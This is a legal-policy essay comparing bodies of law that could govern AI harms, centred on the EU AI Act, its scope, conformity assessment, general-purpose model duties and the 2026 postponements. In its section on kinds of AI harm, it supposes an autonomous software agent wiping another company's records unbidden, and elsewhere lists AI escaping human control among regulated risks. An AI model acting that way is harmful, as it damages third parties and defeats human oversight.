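# The choice of legal framework for AI risk and what it changes

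## What a body of law decides about a harm

A legal frame is the body of law under which a court, an official or a litigant classifies a harm, along with its institutions and remedies. Harms from artificial intelligence often fit more than one frame. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, a lawyer can treat the chatbot as a defective product, or treat the company's claims about it as false advertising. The first law to apply to a model that could help someone design a pathogen may be an export rule, even if the model never hurts anyone. The frame determines who can act on the same facts, against whom, when, and with what result.

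### Six questions

Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) sorts legal methods by the type of sanction, when someone intervenes and who intervenes. Adding what triggers the law, what duty it imposes and what proof it requires gives six questions to ask about any body of law.

1. What triggers it? The trigger is the fact that must exist before the law applies, such as a sale, an injury, a false statement or an export.
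2. Who bears the duty? The duty-holder is the person, company or state that the law obliges to act or refrain.
3. Who may enforce it? Some laws leave this to a regulator or prosecutor, others to private parties. A private party needs standing, the right to bring a particular case before a court. The EU rules in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, for instance, give a claim to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, and let someone else sue on that person's behalf.
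4. Does it act before harm or after? Lawyers call the first ex ante (checks, licences) and the second ex post (suits, penalties for damage done).
5. What must the enforcer prove? In a negligence case the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability the claimant can win without showing any carelessness.
6. What can a court or regulator order? Compensation, a fine and the refusal of a licence are common answers. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it can come before any damage: a court can forbid someone to keep ferocious dogs that have not yet bitten. Private citizens are not always the ones who ask for it. Mondaq's guide to EU product law notes that "qualified entities" can seek injunctions or compensation in the collective interest of consumers.

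*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three points at which law can step in. The state can prevent an act, as when it refuses to let a nuclear power plant operate. It can penalise an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for lacking required sprinklers even if the hotel never burns. Or it can wait for the harm and make the responsible party pay, as in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as accidents. Prevention and the sprinkler fine can both come before anybody gets hurt, so both count as ex ante, which complicates the fourth question.

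Shavell's arithmetic shows how the timing of a penalty affects deterrence. Suppose an act brings a company a benefit of 50 and carries a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society is better off if the company doesn't act. If the law penalizes only harm that actually happens, the company faces a 10 percent chance of losing its assets, up to 1,000. That outweighs the benefit only if its assets are at least 500. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself deters any company with assets of at least 50. Ex post liability therefore deters poorly when the possible damage far exceeds what the defendant could pay. However, it doesn't require the state to know beforehand how dangerous the act was, because the harm itself provides the evidence.

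### One brake failure, four cases

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a wet road and the car hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. Four proceedings could follow, each about a different wrong.

An approval authority would ask whether the car should have been on sale at all. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds conforms to the approved type. The regulation applies when the car is placed on the market, which means made available in the EU for the first time. The manufacturer is responsible even for stages of design and construction in which it took no direct part. A car that does not meet the requirements is in breach from the day it is sold, whether or not it crashes. The authority can refuse or withdraw the approval certificate, but this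 process does not compensate the cyclist. According to the German car industry association VDA, the older procedure mainly tested prototypes, whereas member states must now also spot-check vehicles already on the market.

The remedy is compensation, and the cyclist enforces the law by suing for it. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Liability is strict, so the wrong is the injury itself, and the claimant does not have to show that an engineer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and an older directive of 1985 covers earlier ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the 2026 date forward by one day.

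If the manufacturer had also advertised, with no tests to support the claim, that the car stops in half the distance of any rival, a consumer protection authority could bring a case over the advertisement alone. In the United States, this authority is often a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The wrong would be the false statement and the victims would be the buyers it misled, so the cyclist, who bought nothing, would have no part in the case. The case could succeed even if every brake worked normally, but it would have little basis if the manufacturer had promised nothing about the brakes. A court could forbid the advertisement and, depending on the statute, order penalties or refunds.

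A recall covers every car that may have the same defect as the one that hit the cyclist. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces vehicle safety standards, and its guide for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. A fault found only in the car that hit the cyclist would not qualify, and neither would worn brake pads, which the guide lists as ordinary wear. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but the agency can order one, and if the manufacturer contests the order in court, the agency carries the burden of proof. In a recall, the manufacturer must repair the cars free of charge, replace them, or refund the price less depreciation.

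These proceedings can run at the same time and reach different results without contradicting each other. If worn pads caused the crash, there is no recall, and a claim against the manufacturer would probably fail too. The cyclist might still win a negligence suit against an owner who had ignored the warning light.

### The bodies of law

Six frames recur in disputes over AI. Product safety law sets requirements that a product must meet to be sold, and public authorities enforce them. Its duties fall mainly on the company that puts the product on the market. Product liability law makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, through lawsuits brought after the injury. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. Public authorities can often enforce it even if no one has been physically injured.

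Human rights law protects interests such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial, mainly against the state. Lawmakers also write these rights into rules for AI. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to the EU AI Act's focus on high-risk areas, including biometrics, education and the administration of justice. Under arms control, states accept limits on the weapons they build, hold, use or transfer, and national export controls support those limits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) cites the example of talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Critical infrastructure regulation requires operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, finance and communications, to keep those services secure and running.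 That duty can extend to the AI tools they buy from others.

The divisions also appear in the vocabulary of AI policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a text analysis, sorted the proposals' terms into topics and put civil and human rights, deceptive trade practices, and the protection of critical infrastructure under separate headings. This is evidence of how people draft proposals, and only indirect evidence of how the laws work.

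### Why product safety is not product liability

The i-law treatise *Product Liability* treats product liability and product safety as separate areas of law. Liability law is the civil law under which a manufacturer or supplier compensates an injured person. Safety law governs placing unsafe products on the market and removing them from it, and is enforced with criminal sanctions. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the EU deliberately aligned the definitions in its liability directive with those in its product rules.

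A manufacturer that ships cars with brakes that fail the technical requirements breaks safety law at once, but it owes no compensation until someone is harmed. It can also owe compensation for a car that passed every test, if a flaw the tests missed injures somebody. Under *Relationship to other laws*, a section of the United States Code on vehicle safety, complying with a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that courts build up through their decisions.

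Product safety rules and liability law affect each other. Under the European Union's new directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption that the product was defective, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. A recall counts in the assessment but does not create a presumption by itself. Liability also gives producers a reason to obey the safety rules, because they may otherwise have to pay damages. For that reason, the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) describes liability as underpinning product safety legislation.

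### Four kinds of AI harm

The cyclist's case is easy because there is one victim, one injury and one car to inspect. AI harms are often less clear-cut. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* says they tend to be systemic, occur at scale and make causation hard to show, and that some are still only risks of future harm. Four kinds of AI harm need separating because they pose different problems for the law.

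Injury to an identifiable person, such as a patient who takes a dangerous dose on a medical chatbot's advice, comes closest to the cyclist's case. The European Union's new directive fits such a case fairly well because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury.

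A hiring tool might rank thousands of applicants lower because of their sex or ethnic origin. Each of them loses a chance of a job, few will ever know it, and the pattern appears only in the overall results. The directive is of little use to them, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it.

An autonomous system can also damage third parties. For example, a software agent that works for one company might wipe the records of another, which never bought or used the system, and perhaps nobody told the agent to do so. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm it causes. But the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the company that lost its records would have to rely on some other law.

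The last kind of harm is a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Several leading AI developers have published plans for handling serious risks from their most advanced systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these plans concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Before a catastrophe happens, nobody has been injured and there is no damage to prove, so nobody can sue for compensation. Shavell's point about assets also applies fully, since no company could pay for the damage a pandemic would cause.

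### General-purpose models

Much existing AI regulation developed around systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications, whereas the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and software agents can do many. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this difference changes for the law.

General-purpose models are harder to evaluate than single-task systems. An auditor can test a single-task system against known outcomes because its purpose determines what counts as a right answer. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and further training that later users add. The relevant law also changes with the use, since the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, which raises questions of age-appropriate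 content, client confidentiality and software security. A rule for the model itself has to leave out these particulars and tends to rely on technical measures such as the computing power used in training. Responsibility is also harder to assign. The developer of a general model often cannot foresee its final use, which the developer of a single-task system usually knows, and the law normally limits liability to foreseeable harm. Once another company has retrained the model and built it into a product, a court may be unable to separate the original component from the later changes.

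Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally regulate uses and consequences instead of models. They allow an exception where rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its harms. Their general rule suits the hiring tool, whose harm depends on how an employer uses it. The exception is strongest for catastrophic risks, where remedies after the event may come too late. The EU AI Act has rules for high-risk uses and separate obligations for providers of general-purpose models.

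## Why a risk ends up under one body of law

Lawmakers and officials choose which law applies to a risk based on the powers they hold, the statutes already in force, the drafting models they know and the comparisons that occur to them. Any of these factors can lead them to put the same AI harm under a different body of law, so the nature of the risk rarely settles the choice. Usually several factors influence the choice at once, which makes it hard to say afterwards which one mattered most.

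### Legal power

The European Union may legislate only where its founding treaties empower it to, and they contain no clause on AI. Marusvić explains in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2025) that EU lawmakers instead relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works properly.

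Article 114 can support rules on almost any topic if they serve the EU's internal market, and the EU's Court of Justice decides whether they do. A measure can qualify by removing obstacles to trade between member states, or by removing distortions of competition caused by differences in national law. The obstacles need not exist yet, as the court held in a case about tobacco advertising, but they must be likely and the measure must aim to prevent them. Article 114 is the wrong basis if a law's real purpose is something other than the market, such as public health, and harmonising the market is incidental.

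The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) closely matches these tests. It states that the Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market. It also notes that some member states had already explored their own AI rules, and warns that diverging rules could fragment the market.

A legislature that must show it is removing trade barriers has good reason to write rules about goods, with uniform conditions of sale. A company whose AI system meets those conditions in Portugal can then sell it in Poland, and Poland can't add restrictions of its own unless the Act allows them. Duties apply when the system reaches the market or first goes into use. Before sale, the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the legal requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment, which gives every national authority the same evidence.

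A rule that protected equal treatment and did nothing for trade would be harder to defend under Article 114. The drafters added a second basis, Article 16, which concerns personal data, but only for specific rules on the use of AI in law enforcement for remote biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals and biometric categorisation. Marusvić argues that Article 114 can now support a regulated market with built-in rights protections, but warns that Article 114 is a weaker basis if protecting rights becomes the Act's core aim.

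A law about markets also tends to apply only late in a product's development. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The legal basis is not the only reason for this, since the drafters cite the freedom of science and the need for innovation. If someone steals a dangerous model from a laboratory during testing, the Act may not yet apply.

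National security is further outside the EU's power because the treaties leave it to each member state. The AI Act therefore excludes AI for military, defence and national security purposes. For defence, the EU also considers public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so an image-recognition system that an army uses to select targets is outside the Act, but it comes within the Act if the police later use it to identify suspects. A developer that markets one system for both military and police use has to comply with the Act.

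The limits of EU power explain why the AI Act excludes national security, but not why the exclusion is so wide. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, cites a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice confined the national security exception to what governments do themselves. Once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. The AI Act's exclusion, however, also covers private companies. Member states had sought almost the same wording in 2021 for a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. They also obtained a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention, although the European Convention on Human Rights has none. Vogiatzoglou attributes the width of the exclusion to political will, and the recurrence of the clause in three texts supports that reading.

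Constitutional limits also affect which body of law American lawmakers use. The First Amendment protects many false statements, so a legislature can rarely ban AI-generated falsehoods just for being false. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) describes several alternatives. Some legislators propose disclosure rules, such as watermarks on altered media. Texas treats the falsehood as an election matter and made it a crime to mislead voters with deepfake videos. Other states treat such falsehoods as the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. An invented story about a vaccine fits none of these laws well.

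### The institution at hand

The United States has no general AI statute, so authorities there use the statutes they already enforce. An agency has only the powers its statute gives it, so its lawyers look for facts that would bring a case under that statute. Its investigators, precedents and habits are suited to finding those facts.

Different agencies can put the same thing in different legal categories. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites digital currencies as a parallel to AI. US tax law treats Bitcoin as property, the commodities regulator treats it as a commodity, and digital assets count as securities if they meet the test for an investment contract.

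An institution's remit also limits what it can regulate. The Federal Election Commission extended its disclosure rules for campaign advertisements to websites and advertising platforms. Those rules can cover an AI-generated campaign advertisement, but the commission has no comparable authority over a health rumour.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a mere risk of future harm was not enough to give private claimants standing to sue. Until an AI catastrophe happens, dealing with the risk is therefore left largely to whichever officials have a statute that covers it.

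### Path dependence

Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices easier than others. An existing law gives drafters working definitions, a list of duties and officials who know how to apply them. The companies it covers already have compliance staff and procedures. Anyone who proposes a new framework has to create all of this and defend it against people who prefer what they know.

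In the AI Act's preamble, the European Union states that the rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, a group of product laws from 2008 and 2019. This is direct evidence that the drafters modelled the rules on existing product law. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gave them a reason to write market rules, but it can't fully explain why they chose this model, since lawmakers have also used it for measures as different as limits on tobacco advertising.

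Kaminski traces several other AI rules and proposals to earlier models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary guidance, based its AI risk framework on its earlier cybersecurity framework. A Washington State bill on automated decisions by public agencies drew on the National Environmental Policy Act, the US law that requires environmental impact statements. The proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act combined the environmental model with data protection law. Some of these links rest on resemblances between texts, which are weaker evidence than a statement by the drafters.

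Amending a statute is an even easier way to reuse existing law. Mei and Sag report that in 2024 Tennessee adapted its 1984 law on commercial rights in a person's identity to deal with AI voice cloning, mainly by adding the voice to the name, image and likeness that the law already protected. The change gave a claim to singers whose voices are cloned but not to listeners who believe the recordings, because the wrong is still the unauthorised use of an identity.

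When lawyers move rules from one subject to another within a legal system, the rules can fit the new subject badly. Kaminski draws on research into these "natural transplants", in which scholars warned about modelling rights in wind on rights in oil and gas. The choice of which rules to borrow can also determine who supervises. She observes that a regulator used to data processing would probably bring more relevant expertise to the AI Act than one used to approving lifts.

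### Analogy

Legislators and judges also classify AI by comparing it to familiar things. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 such analogies and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. People who call AI a black box tend to worry about opacity and accountability, while those who call it a weapon think of proliferation and the laws of war.

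1. Invention. Soviet ideologues in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, and research there turned away from building machines that think like humans.
2. The study of a technology's effects. The terms in use influence which disciplines take up the subject and what methods they bring.
3. The political agenda. Campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines gained from a focus on gruesome injuries, which has worked less well against "killer robots".
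4. The choice of policy. If officials think of AI as a product, product safety law looks like the obvious answer. They may then miss risks that arise during development, and effects on rights that don't look like consumer harm.
5. Legislation and judgment. Courts and drafters decide which existing category the technology belongs to.

At the fifth stage, an analogy can decide the outcome. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Under the same statute and on the same facts, a chatbot's developer may get some of that protection if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for what it produces if the court regards it as producing content of its own. International lawyers have likewise compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and these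 comparisons have different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

Maas gives several reasons why lawyers reason by analogy. People use familiar categories to understand something new, and extending an existing law usually takes less work than writing another. An analogy also lets a court settle a case without reopening old disputes about what the law is for. Analogies matter most in international law, where states may need years to amend a treaty.

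Maas's evidence is stronger on whether these effects exist than on how large they are. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority in both groups favoured those policies. Most of his other evidence is historical. For example, the US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and later created Cyber Command. Maas treats the word as a cause, but it may also have been a convenient label for something the military already wanted to do.

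Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make the bolder claim that comparing AI with products, platforms and infrastructure has produced contradictory rules in Europe, the United States and China, a problem they call the "analogy trap". They concede that policymakers often reason by analogy successfully. Their examples show that the regimes overlap, but they don't separate the effect of the analogies from that of treaty powers or existing agencies, which would produce much the same patchwork. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society beside people, states and enterprises, which is also an analogy.

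### Risk regulation as a choice

Lawmakers in both the United States and the EU have tended to describe AI harms as risks, and Kaminski argues that this description already involves a judgment. A harm has happened to somebody, whereas a risk concerns the future and a whole population. Analysts often express a risk as a probability multiplied by a loss, and societies accept some risks for the sake of the benefits. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, that applicant has been harmed, but a regulator who treats such errors as a risk may tolerate a rate of, say, 2 percent across all applicants.

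Most AI risk regulation is meant to make the technology safer, on the assumption that people will use it. A legislature could instead forbid use until someone shows that the technology is safe, as the United States does with new medicines and nuclear reactors. Kaminski counts those regimes as risk regulation in a broad sense, but finds that lawmakers seldom use them as a model for AI law.

Choosing risk regulation brings what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", the tools and problems it has acquired in other fields. It tends to favour repairing a technology over asking whether anyone should use it, and to focus on what officials can measure. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify them. Numbers can also conceal political decisions. When US regulators set limits for carcinogens in food, they used a factor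 of one hundred to convert results from animals to people, which was more a policy choice than a scientific finding. Risk regulation also often gives injured people no compensation. Without their lawsuits, regulators lose a source of information about what is going wrong.

How much of this applies depends on the kind of risk regulation. Kaminski distinguishes four models:

- Quantitative risk assessment grew up in US agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a hazard and usually weigh the costs of reducing it against the benefits.
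- Democratic oversight follows the environmental impact statement. Whoever plans a project must publish an assessment of its risks first, so that the public can argue about it.
- Risk-based allocation comes from a British government review of 2005, the Hampton Report. A central regulator scores firms or activities by risk and concentrates its inspections on the highest scores. Kaminski places the draft AI Act here, alongside its debt to product law.
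- Enterprise risk management leaves the work to the company, which identifies and reduces its own risks continuously. NIST's framework follows this model.

The aims of these models can conflict. A company may examine its own failures less candidly if it has to publish the results. An "impact assessment" can therefore be a public document under one law and an internal exercise under another, so people who demand one may not get the kind they wanted.

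Kaminski's comparison of the texts shows that these laws share tools but have different origins. She predicts from chemicals, nuclear power and similar fields that the old problems will recur with AI. She was writing in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, so she could not observe it in operation. Her point about compensation also needs qualifying for the EU, because the Act leaves existing claims for damages intact. In her summary for Lawfare, she asks regulators to stop relying so narrowly on impact assessments, but she doesn't want to abandon risk regulation.

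### Rights or stability

Mei and Sag agree that EU AI law works largely through risk management. Their explanation is that the EU uses rights as tools to contain disruption and keep a union of separate states stable. They argue against the view, which they associate above all with the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that a commitment to fundamental rights drives European technology law.

Mei and Sag argue that, since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, European states have tried to prevent any one of them from dominating the rest, and that the EU continues this effort through measures such as caps on national deficits. In their account, AI could let one state outpace its neighbours, so the EU has a reason to restrain AI, and shared rights provide common ground for doing so. This is a possible motive, but the argument draws on scholarship about European statecraft instead of records of the negotiations,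 so it is not evidence that anyone who drafted the AI Act acted on that motive. Mei and Sag accept that the history justifies only scepticism. They rest their proof on comparisons between EU and US law on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation.

The United States has a stronger right to free speech than the EU, and that right prevents it from adopting much of the EU's regulation of misinformation. The amount of AI regulation in a country is therefore a poor measure of its commitment to rights. But a legislature can restrict one right to protect another, so this doesn't establish that European rights language is a pretext.

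Privacy is harder for Mei and Sag's thesis to explain, and they expect the most resistance there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals see, correct and erase data about themselves, and authorities have enforced it with large penalties, including a €50 million fine on Google in France. Mei and Sag answer that the EU values privacy as a means of preserving social cohesion. A right can serve that purpose and also protect the person who holds it.

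The AI Act's form reveals little about its drafters' motives, because even drafters who cared only about rights would have had to present the law as a market measure to use Article 114, and the product framework would still have been available to them. The preamble contains evidence of both market and rights motives. Its statement of purpose puts the market first, but it justifies the bans on manipulative AI and social control by appeal to dignity, equality and other Union values.

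Mei and Sag establish that frequent references to rights don't prove a law protects them well. This claim is narrower than their title, but it matters to any country thinking of copying the Act. Advocates of such a law would have to show from results that it protects rights well.

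## Product safety law and checks before sale

European product law follows much the same sequence for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general safety requirements, technical bodies turn them into detailed standards, and the maker shows that its product meets them before selling it. Public authorities then monitor products on sale and can have dangerous ones removed. The EU's AI Act applies this sequence to software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications, and adds separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

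### The trigger and the exemptions

The Act applies to a company once its AI reaches the European market or goes into use there. *Article 2*, in the copy of the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" in the Union, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose models are covered only when they place a model on the market. A provider is whoever develops the AI, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union.

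Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines "placed on the market" to include free services that a business offers commercially. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system it has built, so a bank that writes its own software for sorting CVs has a provider's duties even if it never sells the software.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Act covers internal use of a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. Developers of systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable ones, cannot use this exception.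 But a developer that runs such a model only in its California offices, for purposes unrelated to Europe, has supplied nothing in the EU and is probably outside the Act.

Article 2 contains three exemptions that matter for AI risk:

- Systems and models that someone builds and uses only for scientific research.
- Work to research, test or develop a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into use. Tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a hiring tool on actual applicants, do not qualify.
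- Systems that someone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

A chemistry model that a university builds only for research can remain exempt from the Act permanently. A commercial hiring tool is exempt only while the developer is still working on it. Lawyers dispute how far this exemption protects a developer whose test goes wrong and affects outsiders.

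### A CV-screening tool from design to sale

Suppose a software company in Lyon develops a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a bank buys it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses nearly the same example, in which the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The company first has to classify the tool by its purpose. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places almost no obligations on most AI. In between are systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, and high-risk systems, which carry most of the obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside certification, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight fields that include education, credit and border control. Recruitment is on the list, and the European Commission's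 *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

A provider may argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. Under the European Union's 2024 text, a provider cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, such as a tool that ranks applicants by their personal histories.

The company must then design the tool to meet the Act's essential requirements. It must identify and reduce foreseeable risks. For example, a tool trained on a bank's past hires might mark down people with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers. The training data must suitably represent the people the tool will rank, and the company must examine the data for bias. If nothing else will reveal the bias, the company may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict conditions, and must delete that sensitive data afterwards.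 The tool must keep logs, come with instructions, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and resist attack. Someone at the bank must be able to understand its output and override it.

These requirements set no numerical thresholds. The Act doesn't specify, for example, how accurate a hiring tool has to be or how far its average rankings of men and women may differ. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply that detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

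The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the requirements. The company assesses a CV-screening tool itself, because the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", with no outside body involved, for seven of the eight fields in Annex III. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the company must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and verify that its design process and monitoring plan for the tool match that documentation.

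In the remaining field, biometrics, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. For AI in a product such as a medical device, the assessment the product already needs also covers the AI requirements and often involves a notified body.

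The Lyon company finally signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and affixes the CE marking. The marking on this tool is the company's own statement that it has complied, and no official is required to have looked at the software. A car manufacturer, by contrast, needs a certificate from an approval authority before it can sell a new type of car. If the company later changes the tool's purpose or changes the tool in a way that affects compliance, it must repeat the assessment, unless it planned and documented the change in the original one.

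The bank has duties too. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

### After the sale

The company must monitor how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The company would therefore have to report unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool, even if nobody had suffered physical harm.

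A national market surveillance authority can examine the tool, demand the documentation and order the company to correct it. It can also order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which for software can mean disabling copies already in use. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the other countries. If neither another country nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities have to act as well. An authority can also act against a tool that meets every requirement if it still presents a risk. Breaches of most high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

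Enforcement moves to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if the same company or corporate group makes both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it. The office then has sole authority over the provider, except in areas such as critical infrastructure and policing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, gave the office detailed powers for these cases. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, make the company's promises binding and recover the cost of the investigation. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to step in, and the office must answer within four months. The bank that bought the tool stays under national supervision.

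### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations because a law that classifies AI by use had no obvious place for a model with many uses.

Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the fragments of text a model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line:

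6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

The European Commission estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold is a proxy for the law's actual target, capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can therefore contest the presumption, but it has to argue from what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

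The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

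Unlike ordinary product law, this part of the Act requires no conformity assessment or CE marking for a model, so a company can release a systemic-risk model without any outside body's approval. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but doesn't have to wait for permission. The Act therefore requires a formal procedure before sale for a hiring tool, even if the maker conducts it alone, but not for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

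The AI Office instead has power over the provider once a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but badly for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because nobody can retrieve the copies.

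The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels matter because most of the evidence about a model's dangers is held by the company that made it.

### What the 2026 regulation delayed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them less than a month beforehand.

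| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
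| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the essential requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, so the Lyon company could sell its tool today without taking any of the steps described above. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

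A transitional rule could extend the delay much further. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers a whole type of system, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without an assessment. Software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant". Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

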